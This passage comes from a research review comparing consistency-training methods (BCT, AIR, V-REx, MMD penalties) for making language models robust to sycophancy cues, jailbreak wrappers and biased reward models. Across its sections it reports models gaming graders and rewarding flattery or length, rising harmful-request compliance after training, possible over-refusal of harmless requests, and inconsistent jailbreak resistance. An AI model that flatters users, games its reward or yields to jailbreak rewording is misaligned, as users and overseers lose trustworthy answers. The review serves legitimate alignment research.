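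It is less clear how the clean answers could have been sycophantic. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. The matching procedure might have contributed to the problem. An appendix describes BCT as comparing token probabilities over the overlapping ends of the two sequences, instead of fine-tuning on a saved answer. The clean prompt in the example ends "of 56 and 21" and the wrapped one ends "Is this right?", so if the comparison covered the prompts, it would have matched unrelated words.

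As a side effect, consistency training also made the organisms more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a separate test, their average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before using these methods and to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

### What the models learned to ignore

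A model trained on pairs could learn to ignore one kind of cue, or it could learn to ignore context more generally. Chua and colleagues' experiment helps distinguish these possibilities. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore only a user's suggested answer, then tested it on eight other influences. The table shows how much each one distorted the model's answers. Most rows give the aggregate gap, which is the increase in how often the model chose a particular wrong answer. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of options give how often the answer changed. The control model received extra training on its own answers to clean prompts.

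| Influence | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in earlier examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer placed in its own earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
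| Bets in earlier examples happened to turn out as expected | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |

BCT reduced the eight untrained effects by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control, so the model learned more than just to ignore sentences such as "I think it's B". Training on suggestions also reduced the effect of black squares, which contain no opinion. Training on a single version of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases gave an average reduction of only 20%.

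However, the model did not learn to ignore the order of the options, which had as much influence as before. Rewording a question changed the model's answers as often as it did for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that order is harder to ignore because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to disregard, and the same may be true of paraphrases. They also had no clean version of the prompt to train on, since answer options must come in some order.

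Later experiments show the same uneven transfer. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT on jailbreaks alone reduced the sycophancy gap of Gemma 3 27B by 58%. When they used AttCT to train Gemma 3 4B to resist suggested answers, its sycophancy gap on multiple-choice questions fell from 52% to below 1%. But the model still agreed with users on 77% of questions in a different test, which covers subjects such as politics and philosophy. Gautam and colleagues list that test among the problems none of their methods solved.

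A habit that a model learns can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. The model that had learned to stay calm when users rejected its answers became more vulnerable to misleading arguments, with a gap 14 points larger than before. Its average safety score rose from 53 to 63 when biographical facts came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate with whatever the user seemed to want, including playing a role.

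Ignoring context can also be a mistake. On tasks that required GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a user's errors exactly, BCT lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0%. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models may ignore too much, and that their tests might not have detected this. One of Africa and Mani's wrapped prompts adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A good financial adviser would take that into account, but training on the pair teaches the model to ignore it. Their evaluation measured harmful behavior, so it wouldn't show whether the advice still suited the client.

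Most sycophancy tests have a similar limitation. The user's suggestion is always wrong, so a model that had learned to distrust every suggestion would score very well. Han and colleagues' training prompts also contained only wrong suggestions, but their models apparently didn't overcorrect on average, since the small aggregate gaps left after training were still positive. A developer could test for overcorrection directly by having the user suggest the right answer. An invariant model would be equally accurate with and without the suggestion, while a model that avoids suggestions would be less accurate with it.

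## Results of equalizing average reward or output rates in language models

Paired training compares a model's words or activations on two prompts. Other methods compare only scores or rates, such as the average reward on each type of prompt or the share of answers with some property. These methods don't need a saved answer for the model to imitate, and some don't need paired prompts.

### Penalizing unequal losses

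Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty called V-REx for models that learn from several domains. In a language model, each type of prompt takes the place of a domain. The developer averages the loss within each type and penalizes the spread:

total loss = average of the losses + λ × variance of the losses

Let R₁ be the loss on clean prompts and R₂ the loss on wrapped ones. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so

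total loss = ½(R₁ + R₂) + (λ/4)(R₂ − R₁)²

The derivatives give the effect of a small increase in each loss:

effect of raising R₁ = ½ − (λ/2)(R₂ − R₁)

effect of raising R₂ = ½ + (λ/2)(R₂ − R₁)

If the model does worse on wrapped prompts, the second number is always positive, so improving the model on those prompts lowers the total loss. Once λ exceeds 1/(R₂ − R₁), the first number turns negative, and training can also lower the total loss by making the model worse on clean prompts.

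In the earlier example, the model errs on 10% of clean prompts and 30% of wrapped ones, and λ = 10. This is above the threshold of 1/0.2 = 5, and the two effects are −0.5 and 1.5, so removing a point of error from the wrapped prompts lowers the total loss three times as much as adding a point to the clean ones. But if training can't improve the wrapped prompts at all, the total loss is lowest when the clean error rate rises to 20%. Wang and colleagues, who analyzed this penalty for safety training, prove that if the penalty is strong enough, there is almost always some change to the model that worsens the better context and still lowers the total loss.

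This is the same levelling down that fairness researchers criticize, but Krueger and colleagues accepted it deliberately. They tested V-REx on images of colored digits. Color predicted the label better than shape did in the training data, but the link between color and label was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%, although some of the results relied on settings tuned on the test data. The lost training accuracy had come from using color, so losing it was an improvement. On a standard set of image benchmarks, V-REx did about as well as ordinary training.

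Whether a model should be made worse in the context where it does better depends on why it does better there. Krueger and colleagues warn that V-REx can't distinguish a domain the model has learned badly from one with noisier labels, and that it can make predictions equally bad everywhere. In safety training, a model may do better on one type of prompt only because the grader is more reliable on that type.

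### Holding the reliable prompt fixed

Wang and colleagues' alternative is *anchor invariance regularization*, or AIR. The anchor is a version of a request whose answer a simple rule can check, such as a multiple-choice question. The open versions, which include jailbreak prompts, need a language model as judge. With one anchor and one open version, the loss is

total loss = ½(R_anchor + R_open) + λ(R_open − fixed value of R_anchor)²

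When computing the gradient, the developer treats the anchor's loss inside the penalty as a constant, so the penalty never rewards raising that loss. The anchor's loss can still rise as a side effect, because the same network answers both versions.

If the open version earns more reward than the anchor, the penalty pushes its reward down. Wang and colleagues intend this to protect against a model that has learned to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. The penalty would do harm if the model really were better at the open version, or if the two graders used different scales.

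They combine AIR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For each request, they sample three answers to every version, average the rewards, and compare each open version's average with the anchors' average.

The formal objective averages rewards over all requests before comparing the versions, whereas the implementation compares them on each request. Suppose the anchor earns a reward of 1 and the open version 0 on one request, and the reverse on another. The formal penalty is zero because both averages are 0.5. The implementation measures a gap of 1 on each request, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they do for Model B.

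AIR is still looser than per-input distribution matching, because very different answers can earn the same average reward. In the safety task, the judge scores a harmful answer −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe and friendly one 2.5. A model that always gives a merely safe answer to one version averages 1.25. It would also average 1.25 on another version if 9 of every 14 answers were safe and friendly and the other 5 harmful.

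*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) takes a similar middle position. The developer picks a trait of the answer, samples 128 answers to each of several related prompts, and rewards the model for showing the trait equally often on all of them. One version moves every rate toward the rate on a chosen reference prompt. Another moves all rates toward their average, so it has the same weakness as V-REx. If a model flatters the user in 5% of answers to clean prompts and 45% of answers to wrapped ones, the target is 25%, so training would make the model flatter users more often on clean prompts.

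### What AIR changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics problems. They used different models and procedures to write the versions of the unfamiliar test prompts. The table shows the share of requests that each trained model handled correctly in every version.

| Task and prompts | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
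|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, unfamiliar | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral, familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral, unfamiliar | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The percentages for unfamiliar safety prompts fit a test of 102 requests, of which the three models handled 14, 9 and 62 correctly. The difference between plain GRPO and V-REx could be chance, but AIR's lead is far too large to be. Unlike all the other scores in the table, V-REx's scores on familiar prompts don't correspond to whole numbers of requests. They may come from a different test set or an average of several runs, so comparisons with them are less certain.

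V-REx did little damage in mathematics. Wang and colleagues say this is because a rule can check most of the answers, so reliability differs little between versions. AIR's gain on unfamiliar mathematics problems also depended on the training method. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, AIR lowered the mathematics score from 54.9% to 51.3% but raised the score on unfamiliar safety prompts from 16.7% to 63.7%.

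The same test shows that a model can have a high average score and still handle many requests inconsistently. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the unfamiliar safety prompts correctly but handled only 26% of the requests correctly in every version. A model could get about these scores by failing on just one of the five versions of 74% of requests. Anyone who tried all five versions of a request would then usually find one that worked.

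Wang and colleagues also tested replacing the judge for open versions with a rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". Models trained with plain GRPO and AIR both learned to earn nearly the maximum reward, but only the AIR model had learned to answer safely, according to a stricter judge. The reliable signal from the anchors evidently carried over to prompts with a useless grader.

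Two gaps in the evidence make AIR's advantage hard to interpret. The safety requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the scores don't measure whether AIR, like BCT, made the model refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tried several weights for AIR, judging them on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but describe no similar search for V-REx. V-REx's incentive to worsen the better context disappears when λ is small enough, so a weaker penalty might have done less damage.

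### Reward models that ignore length or flattery

A *reward model* scores a language model's responses, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people chose one and rejected the other. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery in themselves, and the language model will then become wordier or more flattering.

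Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a group penalty because true pairs are hard to make. Given a response of 100 words, nobody can say exactly what the same response would be at 50. They therefore sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' score distributions:

total loss = preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another)

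The sum covers every pair of bins. Equal distributions are necessary for the reward model to ignore length but don't guarantee it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

For the flattery test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of training examples and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained reward models on this data, used each to train a Llama 3 8B model, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of prompts counted as sycophantic. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. The paper is unclear about whether a prompt counted when one of its 50 responses contained the phrase or only when all of them did.

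The conditional version suits this test because the phrase did accompany good responses more often, just as romance reviews were more often positive in the earlier film example. In other tests, neither version was consistently better. When the researchers built misleading associations into restaurant reviews, such as between mentions of food and positive ratings, both versions greatly improved accuracy. On film reviews, the conditional version lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the plain version raised it to 88%.

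Results on discrimination were also mixed. The average effect of a person's age, race and gender on a model's decisions fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the plain penalty. But when the prompt only implied a person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

The penalty balanced response quality and brevity better than directly penalizing long responses did. With larger penalty weights, the reward models ranked shorter responses higher. The researchers interpret this as less bias toward long responses, though a strong enough preference for short responses would also be a bias.

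Researchers have also tried adversarial training for the same purpose. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's representation into two parts. One part predicts people's preferences, and adversarial training removes any information about reward from the other. The paper also tests whether the resulting scores depend on length or sycophancy.

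### Asking for half the biographies to be about women

Only an aggregate target can express a quota, such as a requirement that half of all generated biographies be about women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gave an early method for meeting such a target. The starting model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women.

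The first step is to find the distribution closest to the original model's, in KL divergence, that meets the target. If a(x) is the original probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, the answer has the form

p(x) ∝ a(x) × e^(λφ(x))

Every biography of a woman gets the same extra weight. To raise women's share of the biographies from 7.4% to 50%, the weight must be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Within each gender, the relative probabilities of the biographies stay the same, which preserves the original model's fluency and variety.

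The formula describes the desired distribution but gives no direct way to generate text from it, so the second step is to train a new model to imitate that distribution. The researchers sample texts from a current model, weight each text by how likely it is under the formula relative to the current model, and train the new model on the weighted texts. Whenever the new model gets closer to the target distribution than the current model, it replaces the current model as the source of samples.

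The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of half. The method also allows several targets at once. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets of 40% for biographies about science and 40% for biographies about art, the share about science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and the share about art rose from about 10% to 32%. A requirement for every text can also be combined with one for the whole collection. When every biography was supposed to be about a scientist and half were supposed to be about women, 75% were about science and 29% were about women.

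Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, pursue the same kind of goal with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sample a group of answers, sort them into categories, and reward answers from categories that are too rare. In one experiment, they wanted a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write solutions to mathematics problems equally often in five languages. Suppose that 8 of 16 solutions are in English and 1 is in French. The simplest reward is the target share minus the actual share:

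English: 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30

French: 0.20 − 0.0625 = 0.14

A reward derived from forward KL equals the target share divided by the actual share, minus 1. It gives −0.6 for English and 2.2 for French, which pushes the model much more strongly toward the rare category.

Training only for correct answers made the model favor Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. With the added reward, the languages came very close to equal shares on both sets. Rewards derived from KL divergence usually fit the targets better than the simplest reward did, especially when the target excluded some languages. Across the mathematics and programming tasks, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than after training only for correct answers.

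In some runs, a language that should have been common fell below 2% of answers. When all 16 answers to a prompt are in one language, they get the same distribution reward. GRPO compares answers only with each other, so nothing then pushes the model to try another language.

Kulkarni and colleagues count categories separately for each prompt, so the model has to vary its language across repeated answers to the same problem. They also give a formula that pools the counts over many prompts. With pooled counts, a model could write every algebra solution in Spanish and every geometry solution in French, as long as the totals matched the target. A developer who wants an image generator to show varied doctors probably wants per-prompt counts, since a user who repeats one request could otherwise keep getting the same kind of person.

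### Comparisons on the same model

Demir and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct trial, training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. Every training run used GRPO and the same reward model for helpfulness. One method, *response matching*, penalized differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. Another, *reward expectation matching*, penalized the squared difference between the two prompts' average rewards. Like V-REx, this method can close the gap by lowering the higher average.

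The reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and it favored men over women by about as much. A language model that gave both users the same answers would therefore show a gap in average reward, and training to close that gap would push it to answer them differently. To prevent this, Demir and colleagues tested a third method, which swaps the words for race or gender in an answer and scores both users' answers under the same prompt.

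Plain GRPO had the largest gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions and the lowest scores for equal treatment in open-ended answers. Response matching did well on tests with fixed choices but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a savings goal. Both got a general savings plan, but the Black user's plan also recommended Black-led institutions and community programs that the user hadn't asked about.

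Given the same partial answer, the model's next-token probabilities for those two prompts were almost identical on average. But a few small differences were enough to start a new topic, which the rest of the answer then followed. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, since exactly equal probabilities at every token would give both users the same distribution of answers.

The third method scored best on open-ended answers, and all the methods produced similarly helpful models. None of them made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. Three language models assigned the scores, and their agreement, after correcting for chance, was only fair.

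Every method in this experiment used matched pairs and none pooled rewards across prompts, so the experiment doesn't compare the two targets in general. It also didn't include BCT or OPCT. Those methods need a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well, and neither prompt in a pair that differs in race or gender is the clean one.

No published trial appears to compare training with BCT or OPCT to training with V-REx, AIR or an MMD penalty on the same model and task. Pres and colleagues list training on outputs, activations and behavior rates as alternative ways to reduce sycophancy, but they cite separate studies for these approaches. The published scores are not comparable either. Han and colleagues report the success rate of individual jailbreak attempts, whereas AIR's 60.8% is the share of requests handled correctly in every version, and the models, prompts and judges also differ.

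The researchers could easily have compared the two methods in the flattery experiment. Deleting "Yes, you are right." from a response produces an exactly matched pair, so they could have trained one reward model to give both versions the same score and another with the MMD penalty.
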